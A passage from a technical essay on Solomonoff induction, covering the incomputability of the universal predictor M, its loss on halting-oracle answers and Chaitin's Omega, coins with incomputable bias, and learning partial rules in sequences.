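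M is not computable. Sterkenburg objects that we restricted the rivals to computable predictors because those are the only methods anyone could use, and by that standard M isn't a possible method either. The theorem shows that M predicts about as well as any method we could use, but we can't use M itself.

Levin's wider class does not solve the problem. M belongs to it and dominates all its members, but a method of prediction consists of predictions, and M's predictions cannot be approximated from below, so as a predictor M is outside the class. We might instead count every limit-computable predictor as a possible method. M is then a possible method but not an optimal one, because a limit-computable predictor can contain the oracle box of the last section and incur no loss on it. No other limit-computable mixture would work either, since Hutter proved in 2003 that no limit-computable semimeasure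 dominates all limit-computable measures. Stronger oracles only reproduce the problem at a higher level, and Sterkenburg concludes that no class of possible methods at any level of this hierarchy contains an optimal one.

Someone might still defend M as the best compromise between computability and optimality, since it is nearly computable and nearly optimal among its peers. Sterkenburg answers that one could just as well call it unsatisfactory on both counts.

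The objection seems right about vindication. Reichenbach argued that people should use a method because they can't lose by it. Nobody can follow that advice with M, which isn't computable. People can follow it with a mixture of finitely many computable predictors, which is itself computable, but that pool is incomplete. The box built against the mixture shows how to write a new computable method that beats it by one bit per turn, so the pool has to keep expanding after all. The defence then supports M only as a benchmark, because no predictor anyone will ever run can beat M's loss by more than a fixed number of bits.

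Even the benchmark depends on how predictions are scored. In the discussion that Ebtekar started, Tor Lattimore considers an observer who must name the next bit instead of giving a probability. If the observer follows a fixed rule, some box always emits the other bit, so the observer is wrong on every turn. Over $n$ turns, either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time, so the observer makes at least $n/2$ more mistakes than the better of those two rules. Guessing the bit to which M gives the higher probability is also a fixed rule. On the box that always emits the less likely bit, M's probabilities approach 1/2, which is harmless under log loss, but every guess based on them is wrong. Hutter replies in the same discussion that a predictor making such guesses has to randomise.

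### Powerful predictors are complex

No computable predictor can learn every sequence, and *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows that one that learns every reasonably simple sequence can't be simple itself. A predictor here guesses the next bit of a sequence, and it learns the sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes.

Some simple predictors learn very complex sequences. The rule "always 0" learns any sequence that consists of a million random bits followed by endless 0s. But suppose that $p$ learns every sequence whose shortest program has at most $n$ bits. The box built against $p$ prints a sequence that $p$ gets wrong on every turn, so this sequence must have a complexity above $n$. Its complexity is also at most $K(p)+c$, because the box needs only $p$ and the fixed routine. Therefore

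$$K(p)\ >\ n-c.$$

A predictor for all sequences of complexity up to 1,000 needs about 1,000 bits of its own, even with unlimited time, memory and data.

A predictor only slightly longer than that is enough. Let $h$ be the number of programs of up to $n$ bits that print forever, and suppose the predictor has $h$ built in. To predict bit $k+1$, it runs all programs of up to $n$ bits in parallel until $h$ of them have each printed $k+1$ bits. It then picks one whose first $k$ bits match the box's output and uses that program's next bit as its prediction. Early on, some of these $h$ programs may later stop printing. Once $k$ is large enough, only the programs that print forever get that far, and any that differ from the box have already printed a different bit, so the mistakes stop. Writing down $h$ takes about $n+2\log_2 n$ bits, or about 1,020 for $n=1{,}000$. No program can compute $h$ for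 every $n$.

Legg also finds single sequences that only complex predictors can learn, and his construction happens to be a box that defeats Schurz's simplest meta-inductivist. The pool contains all predictors with programs shorter than $n$ bits, and on every turn the meta-inductivist imitates the one with the fewest mistakes so far. The box emits the opposite bit, so the leading predictor makes another mistake. If any member of the pool made only finitely many mistakes, no leader's total could ever exceed that member's. But every turn adds a mistake to the leader's total, and with finitely many predictors, the leaders' totals must eventually pass any fixed limit. Every member therefore makes infinitely many mistakes. No predictor shorter than $n$ bits learns this sequence, although the sequence's own complexity is only slightly above $n$. Legg attributes the difficulty to the time such sequences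 take to compute, since one simple predictor learns every sequence that a program can print at a reasonable speed.

Mathematicians can find these powerful predictors by proof only up to a point. Suppose a program searches through all the proofs in any consistent formal system that can express the claim "$p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$". When it finds a proof of such a claim for a given $n$, it prints $p$. The program needs only a description of the system and the number $n$, and writing down a number like a million takes about 20 bits. But $p$ would need a complexity of about $n$, and for large enough $n$ that is more than a program this short can print, so the search never succeeds. Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system and machine. Above it, infinitely many predictors have the required power, but the system can't prove that any particular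 one does.

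## A box that answers the halting problem, and one that emits Chaitin's number

A box with a halting oracle inside could use it to defeat M, but it could also pass on the oracle's answers. In a story in *is induction unformalizable?* (Wei Dai, 2005), aliens contact Earth and explain that some laws of physics are not computable. They claim to make sealed boxes that work as halting oracles, answering one question an hour, and they hand over a free sample and offer to sell more. With a working box, a buyer could find out whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The buyer would write a program that searches for a counterexample and stops when it finds one, then ask the box whether that program ever stops.

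Scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong with it. People want to buy, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. It reasons with Solomonoff's prior, which gives halting oracles a probability of zero, so it attributes all the correct answers to "pure chance".

Dai thinks the story shows that Solomonoff's theory doesn't capture what people mean by induction. Most people would doubt the aliens at first and doubt them less as the correct answers accumulated. The AI can't do this, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero.

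### Stronger machines and set theory

One repair is to give the reference machine its own halting oracle. The aliens' box then has a short program, and the new predictor can learn to predict its answers. But by Turing's proof, no program that uses a halting oracle can decide, for every program of that kind, whether it halts. If the aliens return with a box that answers this harder question, the upgraded AI gives their claim a probability of zero, and the same problem recurs after every further upgrade.

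Dai had earlier proposed skipping all these levels. He would measure an object's complexity by its shortest description in the language of set theory, rather than by its shortest program. If that language has an alphabet of $a$ letters, each description of length $\ell$ adds $a^{-\ell}$ to the probability of the object it describes. Set theory can describe the answers of a halting oracle, and those of the stronger oracles above it, even though no ordinary program can compute them.

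The aliens could still offer a device that reports whether any given statement of set theory is true. Tarski's argument for arithmetic also shows that no formula of set theory defines truth in set theory, so this device has no description in that language and its probability is again zero. Dai ends by asking whether induction is impossible to formalise, whether nobody has found the right formalism yet, or whether the intuition behind the story is mistaken.

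Dai returned to the argument in a later post, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*. In the comments, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a device able to answer every question about its own universe is inconsistent, because someone could ask it whether it is about to answer "no" to that very question. The right probability for such a device would then be zero. Dai replied that his device only has to judge the sentences of one language, and that describing the universe around it may require a richer language. He wanted either a method that gives such a device a nonzero probability whatever the language, or a good reason to give it zero. Yudkowsky answered that, for any set of languages someone specifies, none of them can express truth for all of them together.

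This exchange suggests that the demand is too strong for any fixed prior. A prior can give positive probability to only countably many individual sequences, and there are uncountably many. Every prior, including any that a person might have, therefore excludes some boxes. Some priors can still be better than others, but having a gap is not a fault specific to Solomonoff's.

### A million answers in forty bits

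If M predicted the box's answers no better than fair coin flips, its total log loss over a million answers would be about a million bits. To check whether it does, suppose the scientists fix a computable list of programs in advance and ask about them in order. The box emits a 1 for each program that halts and a 0 for each that doesn't.

If we know that exactly five of eight programs stop, we can find out which five by running all eight side by side. Suppose programs 2, 3 and 7 stop within ten steps, program 5 stops at step 90, and program 8 stops at step 4,000. Programs 1, 4 and 6 must then run forever, so the box's answers must be 01101011. Without the count, we could not rule out, just by running the programs, that program 4 would stop at step 4,001.

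The same trick works for $n$ programs, of which $h$ stop. It goes back to Barzdiņš (1968), in *Complexity of programs which recognize whether natural numbers not exceeding n belong…*. The textbook by Shen, Uspensky and Vereshchagin (2017), *Kolmogorov Complexity and Algorithmic Randomness*, uses it to recover all the halting programs up to a given length from their number alone. A program for the $n$ answers needs only $n$, $h$ and a fixed routine. Each number takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, and a few more bits mark where the first one ends, so

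$$K(\chi_1\dots\chi_n)\ \le\ 2\log_2 n+2\log_2\log_2 n+c,$$

where $\chi_1\dots\chi_n$ are the answers. For a million questions the main term is about 40 bits and the second about 9. M's total loss is at most $K$ plus a constant, so it has the same kind of bound.

The bound on M's loss can be lowered from 40 bits to about 20, plus lower-order terms and a constant. As *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (2008) states the lemma, only $\log_2 n+c$ further bits are needed to fix the answers once $n$ is known. The other half of the 40 bits specifies the record's length, which M doesn't need. A program can contain the number of halting programs among the first $2^{20}$ and print all 1,048,576 answers, and its output also agrees with every shorter record. The saving applies only to M's loss. Kummer (1994), in *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively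 enumerable sets*, proves that $2\log_2 n$ is the best general bound on the complexity of the answers themselves.

If the extra terms come to 60 bits, M gives the correct answer a probability below one half on at most 80 of the million questions.

M can predict answers that no program can compute because it is a mixture of programs. Each program that helps M predict is guaranteed to be right only up to some fixed length, because it contains a count for that length and no other. No single program can find the counts for all lengths. These programs are extraordinarily slow, because they have to wait for the last halting program on their list, but their weight in M doesn't depend on running time.

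### Why the loss never stops growing

On a computable sequence, M's total loss stays below a fixed limit. On the oracle's answers it doesn't, although it grows very slowly.

To see why, suppose M's probability for the record never fell below some positive number. This probability can't rise as the record grows, so it would approach a limit $m>0$. Choose a fraction $q$ slightly smaller than $m$, and wait until the record $x$ is long enough that $M(x)<2q$. From then on, at every greater length, the oracle's true answers are the only continuation of $x$ with a probability above $q$, because two such continuations would together have more than $M(x)$.

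Since $M$ is approximable from below, a program that knows $x$ and $q$ could find the right continuation of $x$ by improving its estimates for all continuations of a given length until one passed $q$. It would then have computed the oracle's answers, which is impossible. So $M$'s probability for the record tends to zero, and its loss grows without bound. The same argument works for every incomputable sequence, so only computable sequences keep a positive probability under $M$.

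Suppose the list contains all programs in order of length. Once the box has answered for every program of up to $k$ bits, which takes $2^{k+1}-1$ questions, M's loss is at least $k$ minus some lower-order terms. This is because a fixed routine can use the answers to run only the programs that stop, collect their outputs, and print the first string that isn't among them. No program of up to $k$ bits prints that string, so its complexity is above $k$. The routine computes the string from the answers, so the answers have a complexity of at least $k$ minus a constant, which gives the bound on M's loss.

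M therefore loses about $\log_2 n$ bits on this list, or on average one bit each time the record doubles. At one question an hour, the first million answers take 114 years, and M loses about 20 bits on them, plus smaller terms. The next million would take another 114 years and add about one bit to the loss.

### Predicting the answers and believing in the oracle

So the AI in Dai's story has no reason to call the answers to a fixed list pure chance, because its prior contains much better explanations. One is a computer that runs each program for $10^{10^{10}}$ steps and emits a 1 if the program has stopped by then and a 0 otherwise. This machine is computable, has a short description, and gives the right answer for every program the scientists could run to completion. They could expose it by asking about a program that counts past $10^{10^{10}}$ and then stops, but nobody could wait long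 enough to see that program stop. The AI might well conclude that the aliens are selling an impossibly fast computer, and it would still have a good reason to buy one.

Part of Dai's objection still holds. M eventually assigns high probability to a correct answer on nearly every turn, but it has no component that represents a box which is right about every program. The probability it assigns to the box answering correctly forever is therefore zero before the first answer and still zero after the millionth. In the earlier example of the black ravens, M's probability for the general law tended to 1 because that law was computable.

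An observer with a richer prior, one that gave the aliens' claim an initial probability of one in a trillion, would lose at most about 40 bits on the endless record, while M's loss eventually passes any limit. But to predict with the hypothesis "the box is always right", this observer has to know the right answers, and working those out requires a halting oracle.

The belief could still be useful for predicting other things. A comment under *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* describes a strategy for betting on when programs stop. If the aliens say that a program runs forever, the strategy gives it no chance of stopping at any step. If they say it stops, the strategy gives it a small chance at each step. It also mixes in a fallback in case the aliens are lying. The strategy is computable, so by the regret bound M's loss never exceeds the strategy's by more than a fixed number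 of bits. The example is weaker than it looks, since M has no time limit and could learn to predict the programs' behavior without the box. But more generally, if a computable strategy can use the oracle's answers to predict better, M can too.

Dai's argument therefore depends on what the programs in M stand for. If they are candidate worlds, M rules out every world that contains a halting oracle, and someone who thinks such a world possible is right to object. If they are candidate methods of prediction, M includes every method a computable reasoner could use. The theorems support the second reading, because the regret bound makes no assumption about the box. M can also learn to predict what believers say, but that doesn't answer the objection, because a program can correctly predict the sentence "this box is an oracle" without assigning any probability to its being true.

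### A better way to question the box

The counting trick works only if the scientists fix their list of questions in advance. If they choose each question based on earlier answers, they can get a full bit of new information every hour, and M predicts no better than a coin toss.

They can do this with a number that Gregory Chaitin defined in the 1970s. Feed random bits to the reference machine until they spell out a self-delimiting program. The probability that the machine gets such a program and eventually stops is

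$$\Omega=\sum_{p\ \text{stops}}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

On a toy machine whose only halting programs are 0 and 110, Ω is $1/2+1/8=5/8$, or 0.101 in binary, but on a universal machine its binary expansion never ends.

The scientists first write a program that runs all programs side by side, adds up the weights of those that have stopped, and stops once the total passes 1/2. They ask the box whether this program stops. If the program does stop, Ω is above 1/2 and its first binary digit is 1. To get the second digit, they repeat the test with 3/4 in place of 1/2, or with 1/4 if the first answer was no. Each further halving of the interval gives them another digit of Ω.

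No program much shorter than $n$ bits can print the first $n$ digits, because those digits settle the halting problem for every program of up to $n$ bits. Call the number they form $\Omega_n$, so that Ω lies between $\Omega_n$ and $\Omega_n+2^{-n}$. Run all programs side by side and add up the weights of those that stop, until the total reaches $\Omega_n$. If another program of up to $n$ bits stopped after that, it would add at least $2^{-n}$ and push the total to $\Omega_n+2^{-n}$ or more, which is too high. So all the remaining programs of up to $n$ bits run forever. As before, print the first string that none of the halting ones prints. Its complexity is above $n$, and a fixed routine made it from the digits, so

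$$K(\Omega_n)\ \ge\ n-c.$$

Shen and colleagues credit Claus-Peter Schnorr and Levin with linking complexity to randomness. By their theorem, a sequence that satisfies this inequality at every length is Martin-Löf random for a fair coin. Levin's criterion implies that M's total log loss on such a sequence is never more than a fixed number of bits below the fair coin's. It is also never more than a fixed number of bits above, because the fair coin is one of M's components. M's total log loss on the first million binary digits of Ω is therefore a million bits, give or take a constant.

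Hutter and Muchnik showed by construction that a universal predictor need not answer 1/2 on each turn, but its total loss on Ω still stays within a constant of the loss from always answering 1/2.

The AI's verdict of "pure chance" is a fair description of M's forecasts if the scientists ask for Ω, but badly wrong if they work through a fixed list. Yet both records carry nearly the same information. The first 20 digits of Ω are enough to determine whether each program of up to 20 bits halts, which answers about two million questions on the list. Each turn spent on Ω adds one bit of this information, while the number of list questions needed doubles with each further bit.

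### Could anyone foresee the digits?

Suppose an observer becomes convinced that a box emits Ω, perhaps because they have worked out the first few digits themselves and the box agrees. They still need a forecast for the next digit. If they make it with a computable rule $p$, the regret bound limits how far $p$ can get ahead of M, so the loss of $p$ on $n$ digits must be at least

$$n-K(p)-c.$$

A rule with a 1,000-bit program can get at most about 1,000 bits ahead of a coin-tosser over the whole endless record, and it could do that just by storing the first 1,000 digits. So M's failure on Ω is no reason to prefer any computable reasoner to M.

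M can use digits it can't predict to predict later symbols. Suppose one box emits the digits of Ω and a second box repeats each digit right after it. A simple computable rule gives each new digit probability 1/2 and its copy probability 1, so it loses $n$ bits on $2n$ symbols. M loses at most a constant number of bits more than this rule, even though none of M's components represents Ω.

One objection to this defence is that it is only comparative. Matching rivals that do no better than chance is a small achievement, and an observer with a halting oracle would predict every digit.

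A harder objection is that human reasoners may not be computable. The evidence that they are comes largely from the physics that the aliens say is wrong. If nature contains halting oracles, a brain might use one. Defenders of M can answer that such a person is another source for M to learn from. If the person announces each digit before the box emits it, "copy the announcement" is a computable rule, and M will soon follow it. This reply works only if the announcements are part of M's record, because the regret bound doesn't cover a person who forecasts in private.

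A brain has finite memory and a finite lifetime, so some program must reproduce everything it does, but this doesn't help much because that program may be nothing more than a list of the person's forecasts. If the person correctly foresaw a million digits of Ω, the list would have a complexity of about a million bits, and the bound would allow M to lose a million bits more than the person did.

M's forecasts give someone deciding whether to buy the box almost no help in telling it apart from one that emits coin tosses, because their total loss is nearly the same on Ω as on a typical run of tosses. But a few thousand true digits of Ω might be enough to settle Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which coin tosses can't do. Dai's complaint is strongest here, because the buyer wants to know whether the box's answers are true, and accurate forecasts of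 the next symbol don't show that.

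## A coin whose bias is not a computable number

A box could also use a number like Ω as the bias of a coin, printing a 1 with probability $p=\Omega$ on every turn and otherwise a 0. The law of this box gives the one-symbol record 1 a probability of $p$, so any program that calculated the law would also calculate $p$. Since $p$ is incomputable, the law is not among M's components, and Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't apply.

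There are only countably many computable numbers, so a bias $p$ drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1 is incomputable with probability one. Scott Garrabrant, who was working on how to assign probabilities to logical statements, asked whether M's probability for a 1 still converges to $p$. M's average error tends to zero for every $p$, but it is harder to say whether the error on each individual toss also tends to zero.

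### What it costs not to know the bias

Laplace's rule, which gives a 1 a probability of $(s+1)/(n+2)$ after $s$ 1s in $n$ tosses, assigns the whole record of those tosses the probability

$$\rho(x)=\frac{s!\,(n-s)!}{(n+1)!}=\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{s}}.$$

The coin's own law gives the same record $\mu_p(x)=p^s(1-p)^{n-s}$. Hence

$$\frac{\mu_p(x)}{\rho(x)}=(n+1)\cdot\binom{n}{s}p^s(1-p)^{n-s}.$$

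Everything after the factor $n+1$ is the probability that $n$ tosses of this coin show exactly $s$ 1s. This probability is at most 1, so Laplace's rule loses at most $\log_2(n+1)$ bits more than an observer who knows $p$.

On a typical run, the rule loses only about half as much, because no single count of 1s is very likely. Suppose $p$ is an incomputable number extremely close to 3/4. The most likely count in 1,024 tosses is 768, which has a probability of about 0.029. On a run with that count, the rule loses 4.9 bits more than the informed observer. On a run of a million tosses with 750,000 1s, it loses 9.8 bits more. Both losses are close to $\tfrac12\log_2 n$, which is 5 bits after 1,024 tosses and about 10 after a million.

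We can read this as the number of bits needed to write down $p$ as accurately as $n$ tosses can reveal it. In 1,024 tosses of this coin, the share of 1s typically differs from $p$ by about 1/74, and in a million tosses by about 1/2,300. Quadrupling the number of tosses halves this error, which reveals about one more binary digit of $p$ and raises $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ by one.

M can predict well with a rough approximation of the bias until the number of tosses is large. If the true bias is about 0.751, for example, a component for the 3/4 coin loses about 0.0000038 bits more per toss than the true law, or about 4 bits after a million tosses.

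M has a smaller extra loss on some incomputable biases. Let the binary digits of $p$ be a halting oracle's answers to a fixed list of questions. The first $m$ answers have a complexity of only about $2\log_2 m$ bits, plus smaller terms, and predicting $n$ tosses requires about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ answers. M's extra loss on this coin therefore grows no faster than a multiple of $\log\log n$.

### The guarantee for M

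A program can apply Laplace's rule, so the rule is one of M's components, and M loses at most $K(\rho)+c$ bits more than the rule on any record. Hutter applies this step to computable mixtures in general. If such a mixture predicts a box well, M predicts it about as well, even if the mixture spreads its weight over a continuum of laws and the box's own law is incomputable.

The remaining steps are the ones that proved Solomonoff's bound. The chain rule and Pinsker's inequality never needed the law to be computable; only dominance did, and Laplace's rule now takes over that part. They give

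$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf E\Bigl[\bigl(M(1\mid x_{<t})-p\bigr)^2\Bigr]\ \le\ \tfrac12\ln(n+1)+\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\bigl(K(\rho)+c\bigr).$$

The right side grows with the logarithm of $n$, so after dividing by $n$ the average squared error tends to zero.

Suppose $K(\rho)+c$ is 50 bits. For the coin near 3/4, Laplace's rule loses an average of about 9 bits more than the informed observer in a million tosses, so M loses at most about 59 bits more. The expected squared errors then add up to at most 20.5, and the root-mean-square error is at most 0.0045. The expected number of predictions that are off by over 0.1 is at most about 2,050 in the first million tosses and about 2,220 in the first billion. Unlike the limit for a computable coin, this limit keeps rising, by about 170 for every thousandfold increase in length.

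An observer who only has to guess the next bit needs very little of this. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* proves that guessing whichever bit has been more common so far achieves the best possible error rate, the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, on every random sequence of any coin with a computable bias. For an incomputable bias, the law of large numbers gives the same rate with probability one. Guesses based on M are nearly as good. For the coin near 3/4, the same reasoning as for a computable coin shows that the 59 bits lead to at most about 155 extra mistakes on average in a million turns.

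### Weaker kinds of merging

M merges strongly with computable laws, meaning that its forecasts of all events, including those that depend on the whole infinite future, approach the true probabilities. *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (Ryabko, 2009) shows that no single predictor can do this for all coins. Let $T_p$ be the set of sequences whose long-run share of 1s is exactly $p$. The coin with bias $p$ produces a sequence in $T_p$ with probability one, so a predictor that merges strongly with it must give $T_p$ a positive probability. But these sets don't overlap, so at most ten of them can have a probability above 1/10, at most a hundred above 1/100, and so on. Only countably many can therefore have positive probability, and there are uncountably many coins.

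According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, M merges strongly with none of the incomputable ones. The thesis distinguishes two weaker properties:

| Kind of merging | Which forecasts become right | When |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | any event, however far ahead | at every late turn |
| Weak | any event within the next $d$ symbols, for each fixed $d$ | at every late turn |
| Almost weak | the same as for weak merging | on average over turns, so rare exceptions may continue for ever |

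Laplace's rule merges weakly with every coin, because its prediction tends to $p$ along with the share of 1s. For M on an incomputable coin, the thesis proves almost weak merging. The first step is to show that M "weakly dominates" the coin's law, meaning that M's extra loss per symbol tends to zero with probability one. This already follows from the bound through Laplace's rule, but the proof in the thesis uses coins with rational biases instead. M has a component for each of these coins, and some of their biases are as close to $p$ as we like. Weak dominance then implies almost weak merging, by a theorem that Ehud Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky published in 1996.

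So on almost every run, M's error averaged over the turns so far tends to zero, and the same holds for its forecasts of, say, ten 1s in a row. This is stronger than the bound on expected errors, which also averages over runs.

### Is every late toss covered?

A predictor's total loss can grow slowly even if its errors never stop, and the thesis has an example of this kind. Suppose a box prints only 1s, and a predictor gives 1 a probability of 1 on every turn except turns 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, when it gives 1/2. It loses 6 bits in a million turns, while Laplace's rule loses about 20 on the same record. The predictor's average error tends to zero, but its error is still 1/2 at every power of ten.

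We can rule this out for M on almost every coin by using Laplace's rule again, this time as the law of a box. A box that follows the rule behaves exactly as if it first drew a bias, with all biases equally likely, and then tossed a coin with that bias forever. This law is computable, so M's predictions converge to the rule's with probability one. The rule's predictions converge to the bias that was drawn, so M's do too, and they stay close to it at every late toss. The biases for which this convergence has any chance of failing form a set of probability zero. Since a bias drawn this way is almost certainly incomputable, the answer to Garrabrant's question is yes for nearly all the coins he asked about.

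The argument leaves open whether a particular incomputable bias, such as Ω, is an exception. We could repeat it with the bias drawn from any other computable distribution. This shows that the exceptions have probability zero under every such distribution, but not that there are none.

Whether a mixture's predictions converge can depend on which coins it contains. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* studies mixtures made up only of a countable list of coins. Take two coins, with biases 1/4 and 3/4 and equal weights, and let the record be 0101… After any even number of symbols, both coins have given the record the same probability, so the mixture predicts 1/2. The mixture never gives the record more than twice the probability that either coin gives it. By Levin's criterion, with this mixture in place of M, the record therefore counts as random for both coins,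 but the predictions converge to neither bias. Adding a fair coin would fix this case, because its probability for the record would exceed theirs by a factor that grows without limit, and the record would no longer count as random for the other two.

The paper proves that a mixture of coins converges on every sequence that is random in this sense if and only if the list of biases is dense, meaning that it contains biases arbitrarily close to every number between 0 and 1. If the list has a gap, the mixture fails to converge on at least one of these sequences, as in the example above.

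The rational biases are dense, and the predictions of a mixture of rational coins converge to every $p$ at every late toss, with probability one. This happens because coins whose bias is far from the observed share of 1s lose weight exponentially fast, and the remaining weight lies close to $p$. If M ever fails, its other components must be responsible. Some of them imitate a coin for a long time and then print a 1 for certain. Each of these has a small weight, but for an exceptional $p$ the known theorems don't establish that their combined influence dies out at every late toss. A single component made Hutter and Muchnik's specially built predictor fail, though only on a sequence that the fair coin produces with probability zero. The results above leave Garrabrant's question open for the exceptional biases, if there are any.

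### When a whole family can be predicted

The coins form an uncountable family of sources, yet a countable mixture predicts all of them, in the sense that the average extra loss per symbol tends to zero. Ryabko proves a general result for any family of measures, even one with no list of its members and no natural parameter like $p$. If any predictor, whether or not it is a mixture, succeeds on every member of the family, then some mixture of countably many members does too. This result holds for every member, whereas results about Bayesian priors on large families often hold only for "almost every" member, and it may be unclear how meaningful the prior's notion of "almost" is.

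The result has one version for strong merging and one for average extra loss. In the first, if $\rho$ is the predictor that works, each member of the family must concentrate on a set of sequences to which $\rho$ gives positive probability. The first member picked is one whose set is nearly as probable under $\rho$ as any other, and each later pick adds nearly as much probability as possible to what is already covered. These additions sum to at most one, so they shrink to zero, and after countably many picks no member's set has positive probability outside the cover. The mixture of the picked members then merges strongly with every member of the family. For average loss, Ryabko repeats the selection separately for records of each length and combines the results.

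Any positive weights are enough for strong merging, but the choice of weights matters for average loss. Let component $k$ print $k$ 0s and then only 1s, for $k=1,2,3,\dots$, and let the box print only 0s. After 1,000 symbols, only the components with $k\ge1000$ still match the output. The mixture's total loss is then about 11 bits if the weights are proportional to $1/k^2$, but 999 bits if they are $2^{-k}$. The all-zeros box is not itself a component, so the mixture's loss depends entirely on how much weight it gives to components that stay right for a long time.

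One of Ryabko's conditions for a family to be predictable involves only finite records. It uses the sum, over all records of length $n$, of the highest probability that any member of the family gives each record. For two tosses of a coin, some coin makes 00 certain and another makes 11 certain, while no coin gives 01 or 10 a probability above 1/4, so the sum is 2.5. For 1,024 tosses it is about 41. If we divide each record's highest probability by 41, we get a predictor for records of that length that loses $\log_2 41\approx5.4$ bits more than the best coin, whichever record occurs. No predictor can lose less on every record, because its probabilities can't add up to more than one. A loss of about 5 bits is therefore unavoidable for this family, and Laplace's rule does not lose much more than it has to.

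If the sum grows more slowly than any exponential, a predictor exists for the whole family. If the family contains a deterministic box for every possible sequence, the sum is $2^n$, and no predictor works.

Ryabko also covers all stationary sources, those whose statistics don't depend on when we start watching. One can apply a form of Laplace's rule to the symbols that have followed each block of $k$ symbols, do this for every $k$, and mix the results. That mixture is computable, so by Hutter's step M's average extra loss tends to zero on every stationary source, including those with infinitely many incomputable parameters. Each parameter adds about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits to the total extra loss over $n$ turns. A coin whose bias depends on the previous symbol has two parameters, so the total is about 20 bits over a million turns.

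We can't conclude anything about M from Ryabko's theorem alone, because the members of the successful mixture may be incomputable. For example, the family might contain only the box that uses a halting oracle to defeat M. That box's own law predicts it perfectly, but M loses at least 0.737 bits a turn on it. M works for coins with incomputable biases because a single computable rule already works for all of them.

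## A box that follows a rule only some of the time

Suppose a box emits bits in pairs, and the second bit of each pair repeats the first, as in 00 11 11 00 11… The first bits can come from anywhere, including a halting oracle or an opponent who has studied the predictor, so we can't expect to predict them. But a child will see after a few pairs that the second bit repeats the first, and a good predictor should learn this too.

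Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, asked whether M learns to predict the bits that follow a rule when the other bits don't, a question experts had failed to answer for six years. The question matters when we restate classification as sequence prediction, because a simple rule may connect an image of a character to the character's code even if no simple or computable law governs which images turn up. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give the example of telling black-and-white films from color ones, which is easy even though a law that generated realistic films would be extremely complex.

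### Where errors could hide

If the first bits come from an incomputable process, the box's law is incomputable and Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't apply. As with coins of incomputable bias, we can compare M with a computable rule instead. The obvious rule gives each first bit a probability of 1/2 and predicts with certainty that the second bit will match it. Its log loss is one bit per pair, and M's total loss is at most a constant higher.

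The regret bound only limits M's total loss on both kinds of bits. Suppose M gave every first bit a probability of 0.6 and every copy a probability of 5/6. These multiply to 1/2, so M would also lose exactly one bit per pair, and it could keep giving the copies a probability of only 5/6 forever without violating the bound. If the first bits were fair coin tosses, M could not lose less than one bit on each on average, but an opponent might choose first bits that M predicts fairly well.

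A better rule for comparison would use M's own predictions for the first bits and then copy them. All of M's extra loss would then come from the copies, and a regret bound against this rule would limit it. However, M's predictions can't be approximated from below, so we have no reason to think that M dominates this hybrid. (Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, makes the comparison work for a different universal predictor, whose components can use its forecasts.)

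### What normalised M learns

Lattimore and colleagues represent a partial pattern as a computable function $f$ that takes a record and returns 0, 1 or "no prediction". A sequence satisfies $f$ if every prediction $f$ makes along it is correct. For our box, $f$ returns the last bit when the record has odd length and otherwise makes no prediction.

"Universal Prediction of Selected Bits" proves that if a sequence satisfies $f$, and $f$ makes infinitely many predictions along it, then normalised M's probability for the correct bit tends to 1 on those turns. The theorem assumes nothing about the other bits. From some turn on, an observer who guesses the more probable bit will agree with $f$ whenever $f$ makes a prediction.

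The theorem also holds if $f$ returns no value on some records, as long as it returns one on every record the box produces. For example, the box might print a program that outputs at least one bit, then the first bit of that program's output, then another such program, and so on. To predict the output bit, $f$ runs the program. It would run forever on a program that outputs nothing, but the box never prints such a program.

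Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for rules that abstain by never answering, but they leave the question open. For example, to predict the box that reports which programs on a fixed list halt, a rule could run the next program and predict a 1 if that program halts. This rule is never wrong, but when the right answer is 0, it runs forever. We can't convert it into a rule that announces its abstentions, since that would solve the halting problem.

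### Cutting programs off at their first mistake

Let $x$ be the record so far, $b$ the bit that the rule predicts, and $\bar b$ the other bit. Normalised M gives the wrong bit the probability

$$M_{\text{norm}}(\bar b\mid x)=\frac{M(x\bar b)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}.$$

The proof shows that the numerator becomes small compared with the denominator.

Every program that contributes to $M(x\bar b)$ prints the record and then breaks the rule for the first time. Because $f$ always returns a value, we can detect the break and stop the program there, so that it prints only one finite string. An ordinary program that prints 0s forever contributes to $M(0)$, $M(00)$, $M(000)$ and so on, but a program stopped this way counts towards only one string. The sum of $M(x\bar b)$ over all records at which the rule could be broken for the first time is therefore at most one.

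By a theorem of Levin's, any assignment of probabilities to finite strings that has a total of at most one, and that we can approximate from below, is at most a constant times $2^{-K}$. Changing the last bit of a string also changes its $K$ by at most a constant. Together these give

$$M_{\text{norm}}(\bar b\mid x)\ \le\ c\,\frac{2^{-K(xb)}}{M(xb)}.$$

The ratio on the right compares the chance that random input makes the machine print $xb$ and stop with the chance that it prints $xb$ and then either stops or continues. Stopping at the right place takes extra information. For a run of $n$ 1s, for example, $M$ stays above a fixed positive number while $2^{-K}$ is about $2^{-K(n)}$, which tends to zero.

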